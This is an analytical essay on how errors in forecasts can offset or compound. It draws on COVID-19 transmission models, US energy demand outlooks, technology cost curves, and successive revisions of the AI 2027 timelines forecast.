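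Both versions have the same Rₜ and give the same forecast after any cut in contacts. Their forecasts differ for isolation, because isolating people after 5 infectious days removes 61 percent of infectious time if the infectious period averages 10 days but only 22 percent if it averages 3.3. Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on the decision. The same is true in AI forecasting, where computing power and algorithms have improved together and their contributions are hard to separate.

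### Why the first COVID-19 waves slowed

The best-known dispute of this kind is about why infections in Europe fell in the spring of 2020 after rising rapidly. Government restrictions could explain the fall, but so could voluntary caution or a shortage of people who were easy to infect.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May. They estimated that the reproduction number averaged 3.8 before governments acted and 0.66 at the end of that period. They found that lockdowns reduced transmission by 81 percent, and that all the measures together prevented about 3.1 million deaths.

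Flaxman and colleagues' model let the underlying reproduction number change only when a government introduced a measure, so it attributed nearly all of the decline to the measures. They acknowledge that people would have changed their behavior anyway, which makes their estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted too high, and that more patients would have died in overwhelmed hospitals, which makes it too low. They don't estimate the size of either error, so readers can't tell whether the two roughly cancel.

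In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) reconstructed daily infections without assuming that transmission changed in steps. The results suggest that infections leading to death were already falling in the UK before the full lockdown of 24 March, and that they started falling only a day or two later in Sweden, which had no comparable lockdown. In the journal version, Wood argues that the form of the Flaxman model helped produce its conclusion. Governments introduced their measures so close together that it was impossible to tell from the deaths which one had worked, and the statistical method favored a few large changes over several small ones.

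Flaxman and colleagues checked their result by letting the effect of lockdown differ freely between countries, and found it large everywhere. But this check still assumed that transmission changed in steps. They also point out that independent studies found similar reproduction numbers, such as 0.67 in France compared with their 0.68. This agreement is good evidence that transmission had fallen to about that level, but not that lockdown caused the fall.

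### Uneven susceptibility

Gabriela Gomes, a mathematical epidemiologist, had argued since early 2020 that the models neglected differences between people. Those who catch an infection most easily tend to catch it first, so the people who remain are harder to infect. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common choice, then

Rₜ = R₀ × s^(1 + ν²),

where s is the share of people not yet infected and ν is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. If everyone is equally susceptible, infecting 20 percent of people lowers the reproduction number by 20 percent. If ν is 1.41, the exponent is 3 and the same infections lower it by 49 percent.

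Colombo, Mellor and colleagues, a group that included Gomes, added this exponent to the Flaxman model in *Trajectory of COVID-19 epidemic in Europe* (2020). The new version fitted the deaths better and predicted the following 14 days more accurately. It also reduced the estimate of deaths without interventions from 3.2 million to 262,000. The group concluded that growing immunity explained most of the slowdown.

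In a published commentary, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) raised the simpler objection that the reproduction number must fall anyway as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is true, but it explains little of the slowdown by itself. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that at most 4 percent of people had been infected, which would lower a reproduction number of 3.8 only to about 3.6 if everyone were equally susceptible. Immunity can explain the slowdown only if people differ extremely in how susceptible they are or how many others they meet.

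Colombo and colleagues also concede that their data cannot distinguish uneven susceptibility from any other process that lowers transmission smoothly over about a month, such as growing public caution. Their better fit therefore supports a gradual fall in transmission much more strongly than it supports immunity as the cause.

### Later evidence

To estimate infections from deaths, modelers have to assume what share of infected people die, and antibody surveys tested this assumption directly. Flaxman and colleagues assumed about 1.1 percent, which implied that 5.5 percent of people in Spain had been infected, close to the result of a large survey there. Colombo and colleagues preferred 0.3 percent, which would imply that about 20 percent had been infected. They say that their conclusion holds for either value, but their estimate that immunity stops the epidemic once 15 percent of people have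 been infected depends on the lower one. With a fatality rate of 1.1 percent, that threshold would be about 4 percent.

The virus then returned across Europe after governments relaxed their restrictions. By the Flaxman estimate, 0.85 percent of people in Germany had been infected by 4 May 2020, or about 3 percent if the lower death rate is right. The next winter's wave infected about 9 percent. If immunity had ended the first wave, the second should not have been much larger unless winter had raised the herd immunity threshold several-fold. This is strong evidence that immunity was not the main reason the first wave ended in Germany, although it may have made a smaller contribution.

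The UK evidence also counts against the idea that only a full lockdown could have reversed the first wave. Wood reports that the country's main infection surveys, which became available later, support a decline that began before the lockdown. But that timing does not show how much of the decline came from voluntary caution and how much from the official advice and weaker measures already in place.

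It also doesn't show that the lockdown was useless. In a later paper, *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood and colleagues write that realistic differences between people can easily halve the predicted size of a wave. Johnson points out in a reply, *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025), that a lockdown can save many lives by making infections fall faster, even if they would have fallen anyway. Deaths fell by 28 percent a week during the lockdown of early 2021. If they had fallen by 10 percent a week, Johnson's hypothetical alternative, total deaths during the decline would have been nearly three times as high.

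Müller, Lorke and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulent Epidemics*, looked for evidence in the differences between German counties during the winter of 2020–21. They considered whether these differences could come from clustering, in which people mostly infect others in their own circles, combined with an equal reduction in risk everywhere. In simulations with only these two factors, the set of worst-hit counties changed more over the winter than it did in reality. Simulations that added uneven susceptibility and uneven numbers of contacts matched the data better.

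For a given reproduction number at the start of the winter, clustering made the simulated wave larger, while the other two differences made it smaller. Müller and colleagues warn modelers not to "tacitly assume that the net effects of heterogeneity roughly cancel". In their best-matching simulations, 20 to 35 percent of people would have caught the virus without further precautions. A model with no differences between people gives about 51 percent for the same starting reproduction number of 1.4. Only about 9 percent actually caught it, so differences between people seem to explain part of the gap between 51 and 9 percent, and changes in behavior or policy the rest.

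This comparison is only qualitative, and the simulated population is highly simplified. Müller and colleagues also cannot tell whether some people were naturally more susceptible or just took fewer precautions. They decline to draw any conclusion about the first wave.

### Fitting two epidemics together

Mohammed, Robertson and Gomes (2025) used simulated epidemics in *On the simultaneous inference of susceptibility distributions and intervention effects* to find out when data can separate the effects of uneven susceptibility from those of interventions. In one test, susceptibility was uneven and there was no intervention. A model that assumed equal susceptibility accounted for the slowdown with a 65 percent cut in contacts that never happened, but it fitted the data so badly that a careful modeler would have noticed.

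When they added a real 70 percent cut, the same model estimated 76 percent. This error is much smaller but would be much harder to detect, because the model fitted nearly as well as the correct one. The more flexible model made the opposite mistake when everyone was equally susceptible and there was a real intervention. It estimated a little variation in susceptibility that did not exist.

Mohammed and colleagues recommend fitting two related epidemics together. For example, two regions might lock down on the same day, one with 1 percent of people already infected and the other with 10 percent. If the lockdown reduces contacts equally in both, any remaining difference in transmission comes from immunity. The reproduction number should be about 9 percent lower in the second region if everyone is equally susceptible, and 25 percent lower if susceptibility varies and ν is 1.41.

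This works only if the regions are otherwise alike and the model describes susceptibility correctly. *On the simultaneous inference of susceptibility distributions and non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2026), a University of Strathclyde thesis, found that fitting two epidemics together while assuming the wrong distribution of susceptibility can produce a precise but biased estimate. For the first wave in England and Scotland, the estimated variation in susceptibility still depended on how the model represented the interventions and on the assumed delay between infection and death. Contact tracing may measure this variation more directly. According to *Detecting and quantifying heterogeneity in susceptibility using contact tracing data*, it can provide estimates early in an epidemic without any other data.

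### Separating bad assumptions from bad models

A forecast from a good model can also fail if the world changes in a way the forecasters did not assume. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, made it possible to study this kind of failure separately from errors in the models. It asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same sets of assumptions, or scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake, and then combined their projections.

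*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions behind 14 rounds of projections with what happened. Most rounds had a low and a high value for each of two uncertain quantities, and the true value fell between them in 14 of the 19 cases that could be checked. But in half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

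The evaluation excluded the weeks after such a variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to reality. The combined projection's 95 percent intervals contained the true figure about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for a typical single model. Combining the models helped, but the true figure still fell outside the intervals about four times as often as it should have.

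The Delta and Omicron variants show why the separation is useful. Before the Delta wave, the scenarios assumed a realistic range for how easily the variant spread, but the projections still missed the wave's timing and size. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people's behavior changed. For the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good.

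If the models are sound, the most realistic scenarios should give the most accurate projections. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons, and Howerton and colleagues conclude that the combined projection was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons. The choice of scenario sometimes made little difference, so the other 18 are not all cases of offsetting errors. The researchers also lacked the data to check assumptions about restrictions, so they could not always tell which scenario was closest to reality.

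A more direct test is to rerun old projections with corrected assumptions. If a projection becomes less accurate, an error in the model had probably been offsetting an error in the assumptions.

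## Energy demand and technology costs: accurate totals from inaccurate parts

Epidemiologists may have to rerun an old projection to find out whether its errors offset each other. For energy forecasts, simple arithmetic is often enough, because forecasters publish the parts of each forecast along with the total.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published its Annual Energy Outlook since the early 1980s. Each outlook projects national energy use, usually one or two decades ahead, along with economic growth, energy use by sector and the mix of fuels. The EIA also measures actual energy use, so reviewers can check an old outlook part by part. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, call the error in the total "visible", because users see it, and the component errors that combine to produce it "invisible".

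They report the mean percentage error, which keeps the signs of the errors and so shows whether the forecasters tend to forecast too high or too low. They also report the mean absolute percentage error, which ignores the signs and shows the typical size of the errors.

### Errors that cancel between sectors

Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, checked the outlooks for industry, transportation, homes and commercial buildings. In five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998, the mean percentage error for total energy use was only 0.1 percent. But on average the forecasts were 5.9 percent too high for industry and 4.5 percent too low for transportation. Winebrake and Sakva found no sign that the forecasts for any sector had improved over two decades.

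The 0.1 percent figure slightly overstates the forecasts' accuracy because it is a signed average, in which errors cancel across years as well as across sectors. O'Neill and Desai put the mean absolute error in total energy use at about 2 percent for horizons of up to nine years, which is still a good record.

There is no obvious reason why an overestimate for factories should match an underestimate for cars and trucks, and in later outlooks the two did not match. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which compares every outlook since 1994 with what happened, shows that the 2003 outlook's projections for 2012 were too high in all four sectors, by 21 to 31 percent.

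Errors in forecasts of individual electricity sources tend to offset each other because generation from all sources has to add up to demand. A modeler who expects too much from coal will leave too little for everything else. In its 2012 outlook, for example, EIA overestimated coal generation in 2015 by 229 billion kilowatt-hours and underestimated gas generation by 204 billion. This offset is dependable only for the total amount of electricity. Coal power releases roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as gas power, so the same two errors don't cancel in a forecast of emissions. Across all the outlooks since 1994, EIA found an average error of 9.2 percent for total energy use and 14.6 percent for carbon dioxide emissions.

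### Economic output times energy intensity

Another way to divide the total is to write it as a product:

energy use = GDP × energy intensity,

where GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything the economy produces and energy intensity is the energy used per dollar of it.

Suppose a forecaster projects GDP 20 percent too low and energy intensity 25 percent too high. Projected energy demand, the product of the two, is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.00 times the true value. Correcting only the GDP projection would make the total 25 percent too high, and correcting only the intensity would make it 20 percent too low. The two percentages differ because errors in a product cancel exactly only when their multipliers, here 0.8 and 1.25, are reciprocals. If GDP were 20 percent too low and intensity 20 percent too high, the total would be 4 percent too low.

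(This holds energy intensity fixed while GDP changes. In EIA's models the GDP projection also affects intensity somewhat, so rerunning the model with better GDP figures could give a different answer.)

O'Neill and Desai found large errors of this kind in the outlooks published from 1982 on. For horizons of up to nine years, the mean absolute errors in GDP and energy intensity were each about 3 to 7 percent. Beyond ten years they grew to between 10 and 20 percent, but the error in total energy use at 10 to 13 years was only 3 to 4 percent. At these horizons the GDP projections were usually too high and the intensity projections too low, the opposite of the example above.

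At short horizons the signs were reversed because EIA's starting figure for GDP was consistently too low. The starting figure for energy intensity is energy use divided by GDP, so if GDP is 5 percent too low, intensity comes out 5.3 percent too high, and multiplying the two still gives the right energy use. Both errors come from the same GDP figure, so they will cancel as long as intensity is calculated this way.

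The long-run errors had no such link. In EIA's models a bigger economy uses more energy, so projecting too much growth should have made the energy projections too high. Something else was lowering them. O'Neill and Desai suggest several possible causes, including overly high energy price projections and too much optimism about efficiency, but they did not test them, so it remained unclear why the two errors were the same size.

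They rightly warned that improving either projection alone would make the total less accurate, and that the good record might end if the errors stopped canceling. They also quoted Hans Landsberg, who in 1985 looked back at an energy projection he had helped to make in 1963 and found that the accurate figures almost always came from large offsetting errors. "Nor can you bank on offsetting errors," Landsberg wrote. "Errors can also be compounding."

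### The errors stop canceling

Within a few years the errors were compounding. The figures below, from EIA's 2022 review, compare what each outlook projected for ten years after its first year with what happened.

| | 1994–1996 outlooks | 2001–2007 outlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Average GDP growth | 0.8 to 1.0 points a year too low | 1.3 to 1.4 points a year too high |
| Energy intensity | 20 to 23% too high | 5 to 12% too high |
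| **Total energy use** | **within 2%** | **16 to 23% too high** |

EIA's projections of energy intensity were much more accurate in its 2001 to 2007 outlooks than in the 1990s, but its projections of total energy demand were much less accurate. In the 1990s, EIA underestimated economic growth, which offset its overestimate of energy intensity. In the later outlooks, it overestimated growth because it did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis, so the smaller intensity error was no longer offset. Anyone judging the outlooks only by their totals would have wrongly concluded that the earlier intensity projections were better.

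About half of the 20 to 23 percent error was already present in the first year of those outlooks, probably because statisticians later revised the GDP figures. Such revisions may also help explain why O'Neill and Desai, who used older figures, found errors in the opposite direction for the outlooks of the 1980s. The half that developed after the first year also shrank in the later outlooks, so better statistics can't be the only reason for the improvement.

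The 1994 outlook shows the change within a single forecast. (The GDP errors here follow from dividing the error in the total by the error in intensity.)

| Projection for | GDP | Energy intensity | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 21% too low | 27% too high | 0.5% too high |
| 2009 | 16% too low | 32% too high | 10% too high |

The figures for 2005 are nearly the same as those in the worked example. The recession then brought actual GDP closer to the level EIA had projected in 1994. The GDP error shrank and so offset less of the error in the other direction. This accounted for slightly more than half of the total's loss of accuracy.

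EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that actual energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s and that projections have kept exceeding it. EIA attributes this to slower growth after 2008, the COVID-19 pandemic, a shift toward less energy-intensive business, and new efficiency rules for cars, appliances and buildings. Coal use fell faster than projected, while oil, gas, wind and solar production grew faster than projected.

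Some of these errors come from the design of the main projection, which EIA calls the Reference case. It assumes that current laws stay the same and that tax credits end on schedule. In Musgrave's terms this is a domain assumption, since the projection applies only if no new energy laws pass. EIA describes its 2026 outlook as "not a set of predictions", but many people use the outlooks as predictions. They could have foreseen the direction of these errors, because new laws have usually reduced energy intensity and Congress has repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar power.

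### Who can rely on the total

In the 1990s, an official who needed to know only how much energy the country would use in total five years later could reasonably have relied on the outlook, because its record at that horizon was good and the economy was growing fairly steadily. The errors inside the forecast did no harm, although the official would have been wise to ask how a recession would affect the total.

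Electricity prices are a more recent example. EIA's projections of them have been off by about 10 percent on average, compared with about 47 percent for the price power stations pay for gas and about 20 percent for the price they pay for coal. EIA says that cheaper gas and renewable power offset rising spending on equipment and regulatory compliance. A factory owner could have used the electricity projections to budget with little trouble, but the offsetting would not have helped a gas company deciding whether to drill, because its profits depend on the gas price.

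Offsetting errors can make a forecast's total accurate, but they don't help anyone who uses only one of its parts. In 2002 the Bush administration set a goal of cutting carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of GDP, by 18 percent in ten years. To judge how hard that would be, officials needed to know how far intensity would fall without new policy. O'Neill and Desai found errors of more than 15 percent in ten-year projections of energy intensity, nearly as large as the goal.

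An analyst who combines parts from different forecasts is even worse off. Suppose a bank multiplies its own, better GDP forecast by EIA's energy intensity. In the worked example, the bank would replace a perfect total with one that is 25 percent too high, even though it had good reasons for every step. The same problem arises when someone asks how much energy the country would use if growth were one percentage point faster, because the answer depends on the intensity figure rather than on the total that has been checked.

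Forecasters can correct the parts. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* examines 14 combinations of fuel and sector and reports that many of the errors kept the same direction over time, with some as large as 7 percent a year. Errors that persistent are good candidates for correction. The safest course is to publish the corrected parts and recalculate the total from them, even if the new total fits past data less well.

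### Two rules for falling costs

Wind and solar power grew faster than the EIA projected, partly because they became cheaper so quickly. Forecasters use two rival rules to predict how fast a technology's cost will fall.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In its general form, the rule is that cost falls by the same percentage each year. Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who reported in 1936 that airplanes became cheaper to build as factories built more of them. Here the rule is that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. In symbols, with t for time and Q for cumulative production,

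Moore: cost = A·e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B·Q^(−w).

If w is 0.3, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by about 19 percent.

Under Moore's law, costs fall over time because scientists make discoveries and other industries produce better tools. Costs fall under Wright's law because people learn by making the product, which they can't do while a factory is idle.

It is surprisingly hard to tell which is right. Suppose cumulative production grows by the same factor G every year, so that Q = Q₀Gᵗ. Putting this into Wright's law gives

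cost = (B·Q₀^(−w))·e^(−(w ln G)t),

which is Moore's law with m = w ln G. As long as production grows steadily, both curves fit the data equally well, and more years of the same growth won't separate them.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) compared six forecasting formulas, including Wright's law and Moore's law, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind because output of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, which is the condition under which the two rules coincide. Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier that they could coincide in this way.

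*How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond et al., 2018) reports a similar result for 51 products and technologies. Forecasts based on production often differed little from forecasts that assumed costs would fall exponentially.

These tests measure forecasting under steady growth well, and someone planning for more steady growth can use either rule. But they provide only weak evidence about which explanation is right, because the explanations made the same predictions in most of the data.

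### What happens when production slows

Suppose both explanations are partly true. A technology's cost falls by 2 log points a year with time alone, and by another 0.3 log points for each log point of growth in cumulative production. (A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or about 1 percent.) Cumulative production has grown by 30 percent annually for years, which lowers the cost by 0.3 × ln 1.3, or 7.9 log points, each year. The cost therefore falls by a total of 9.9 log points a year.

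One forecaster fits Moore's law to this record and another fits Wright's law. Both laws fit perfectly. Then growth in cumulative production drops to 10 percent a year.

| Yearly fall in cost, in log points | 30% production growth | 10% production growth |
|---|---|---|
| From time | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| From production | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| **True total** | **9.9** | **4.9** |
| Time-only forecast | 9.9 | 9.9 |
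| Production-only forecast | 9.9 | 3.6 |

The time-only forecast overstates the effect of time by 7.9 points and omits the effect of production, which was also 7.9 points, so the two errors cancel. When growth slows, the first error stays at 7.9 points but the second shrinks to 2.9, and the forecast fall in cost is 5 points a year too fast. The production-only forecast instead omits the effect of time and overstates the effect of production. Fitting Wright's law to the record gives a w of 0.376 instead of 0.3, so when growth slows, the forecast fall is 1.3 points too slow.

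The forecast's error would grow gradually. If factories had been increasing their output by 30 percent a year and that growth suddenly fell to 10 percent, cumulative production would still grow by 25 percent in the first year, because the slower growth takes time to show in the running total. The true fall in cost would be 8.8 points that year, 6.7 in the fifth year and 5.8 in the tenth. A forecaster who checked the time-only rule after a year would find it off by about one point, which is easy to dismiss as noise. After ten years the cost would be about half its starting level, compared with the forecast of 37 percent.

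The choice between the rules matters to a government considering a production subsidy. Suppose the subsidy would raise the growth of cumulative production from 10 to 30 percent. The cost would then actually fall 5 percentage points a year faster. The time-only forecaster expects no benefit and the production-only forecaster expects 6.3 points, although both have the same flawless record.

William Nordhaus warned about the second error in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). He argued that estimates of how much producers learn from production will generally be too high because they include improvements that would have happened anyway. Higher sales can also be the result of a product becoming cheaper, rather than the cause. An energy model that uses the inflated estimates uncorrected will be biased toward whichever technology appears to have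 the highest learning rate.

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need a period when production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studies the Second World War, when the American military ordered what it needed largely regardless of price, and production no longer grew at a steady rate. The paper attributes the fall in the cost of military products about equally to experience and to a trend over time.

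Wartime factories made huge numbers of aircraft and other weapons under unusual pressure, so the same split may not apply to solar panels or computer chips. If it did, halving the growth rate of cumulative production, measured in log points, would slow the fall in cost by a quarter. A forecast based only on time would predict no slowdown, and one based only on production would predict twice the actual slowdown.

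## AI timelines: the errors found in the AI 2027 forecast and its successors

AI forecasters also have a rule based only on time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and describes how the length of tasks AI can finish grows.

Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to do it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

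Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Forecasters get a date by extending the line until it reaches a horizon long enough for AI to do a whole job, such as programming at an AI company.

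The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, names three things the straight line leaves out. AI companies can't keep adding computing power and staff at recent rates, which should bend the line down. AI already does some of the research that improves AI, which should bend it up. Later doublings may be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, and that would bend the line up too.

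Nothing makes these omissions equal in size, so a forecaster can't justify keeping the straight line by assuming that they roughly cancel. The gap between them may even grow, since a lab that runs short of computing power will also have weaker AI helpers at any given date. The group's forecasters tried to model each effect instead of relying on cancellation.

To do so, they replaced time with effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the software's efficiency. If a lab uses 2.6 times as much computing power as last year and its software is 5 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 13-fold. Software gets more efficient through research effort, which combines human labor, AI labor and experiment compute (the computing power researchers use to try out ideas). This creates a loop, because more effective compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI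 adds to research effort.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and other authors had later medians. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

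The scenario came with a model that forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The group's later forecasts use a slightly lower threshold, the automated coder, which can do all the coding work of a leading AI project. A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

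The simpler of the model's two methods extends the time-horizon trend. It starts from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while a second forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, thought 1.5 months would be enough. Each gave roughly equal weight to two curves, one with a constant doubling time and one on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, their central figures imply these waiting times:

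| Horizon needed | Doublings | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortens the total time to account for AI helping researchers along the way.

### titotal's critique and the reply

Two months later, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, examined the code. One objection is that, on the curve with shrinking doubling times, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, because the doubling times form a geometric series, 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), with that sum. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay AI's arrival at the 10-year threshold by only eight months.

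On this curve, measurements of what AI can do now hardly affect the date, which depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10 percent. The original model included no uncertainty about the 10 percent.

titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Each has three adjustable parameters, and the fits are almost indistinguishable. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months. Wright's law and Moore's law posed the same problem, but there a change in the growth of production could separate the rules. Here forecasters can only wait, or argue about which curve makes more sense.

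The most damaging finding was that the formula for how much AI speeds up research had the wrong slope. The forecasters had set it so that AI made research about 10 percent faster at the start of the simulation, which matched their estimates. But when titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution over that period was 3 to 30 percent.

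The model's other method, which first forecasts when AI will match the best humans on a set of research tasks, provides a smaller example. The forecasters reported that changing the highest score AI could ever reach, from 1.75 to 2.25, made little difference. But every value they tried was above the best human score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have matched the best humans. In any case, titotal discovered that the program did not use the curve to which this ceiling applied. The forecasters had entered the dates themselves, and Lifland explained that the curve had only informed their choice.

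The forecasters rejected most of the critique, but they attributed the model's failure when run backwards largely to a bug and paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. Combined with a few of the forecasters' own corrections and others from Peter Johnson, another critic, the fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

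The AI 2027 forecasters continued to defend the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth in AI time horizons. They argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible with finite effective compute, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They decided that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight than 45 percent. titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier for AI, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones.

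The forecasters' argument gives good reason to expect an upward bend eventually, but it doesn't show how sharp the bend is or whether it comes before the automated coder. So the two sides disagree even about the sign of this error. titotal thinks the weight on the curve made the forecast too early, while the forecasters think they gave the curve too little weight, which would have made it too late.

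### Five years, all in one direction

In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. The old model had given a date of January 2027 for the superhuman coder, with every parameter set to Lifland's median value and doubling times assumed to shrink. The new one gave December 2031. The forecasters published a breakdown of the difference, which amounts to a list of the old model's errors and their directions. In the table, a minus sign means the error made the old date too early.

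| What the old model got wrong | Error in the date |
|---|---|
| Parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about −1 year |
| Too much help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | about −2 years |
| Too much growth in the leading project's computing power and staff | about −1 year |
| No experiment compute, so that labor was the only input to software progress | about −1 year |
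| **Total** | **about −5 years** |

More than half of the first year came from new data showing that AI's 80 percent time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland had predicted.

The two-year item has two parts. First, the old model implied, without the forecasters noticing, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In fact the speedup fades, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Suppose that each time efficiency quadruples, it takes twice as much research effort to keep it growing at the same rate. Doubling research effort then speeds up growth only until efficiency has quadrupled. Second, the forecasters overestimated how much a partly capable AI speeds up research, and a bug caused about half of that overestimate.

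All four errors pointed in the same direction, so none offset another. By the forecasters' own accounting, it would have been wrong to defend the January 2027 date by saying that the model's mistakes probably cancelled. If each error had been equally likely to point either way, all four would have pointed the same way one time in eight, so the pattern could be luck. But three of the four involve limits on growth that the old model left out or set too loosely, and a team writing a story about very fast progress may be more likely to overlook what slows progress than what speeds it up.

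The list's split between items is approximate because the changes interact. For instance, automated programming speeds up research less once experiments need computing power. More importantly, the list shows only how the old model differs from the new one, so if the new model forecasts progress that is too slow, some of the five years are not errors in the old model.

### Allowing for errors nobody has found

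Lifland and Kokotajlo both set their forecasts later than the new model's dates. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and Lifland moved it to mid-2032. This was partly because the model assumes that improvements in training data keep pace with improvements in algorithms, and Lifland suspected that data would be harder to come by. The rest of the adjustment was an allowance for mistakes that nobody had found yet. Kokotajlo added a year, despite an intuition that the automated coder was less than five years away.

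Lifland justified the allowance by experience with the old model, which had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland had pushed that back to 2030, and the later date had come to look better. Macroeconomists make the same kind of adjustment, called an intercept correction, and it helps only if the new model errs in the same direction as the old one. One earlier model is little evidence that it will, and forecasts of AI progress more broadly have erred in the opposite direction. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress.

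Lifland handled the speed of progress after the automated coder more carefully. Unknown mistakes probably made the model too fast there as well, but leaving out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy made it too slow. Lifland judged the omission to be the larger error, rather than assuming the two cancelled, and raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43 to 60 percent. The sizes of both errors are guesses, but critics can see and dispute them.

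### The 2026 updates

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the original scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The figure is an average of very different measures, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. In August, AI's speedup of research, on which the scenario's later chapters depend, was much further behind schedule than most of the other measures. The forecasters said this was partly because they had overestimated the speedup at the scenario's starting point.

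*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives to the time horizon. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. In a simple version of the uplift method, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

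All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each method only sets how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculates when a company will have that much. If the model is wrong about how fast effective compute grows, the error affects all three dates, as with the ten resistors calibrated against one standard. The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views.

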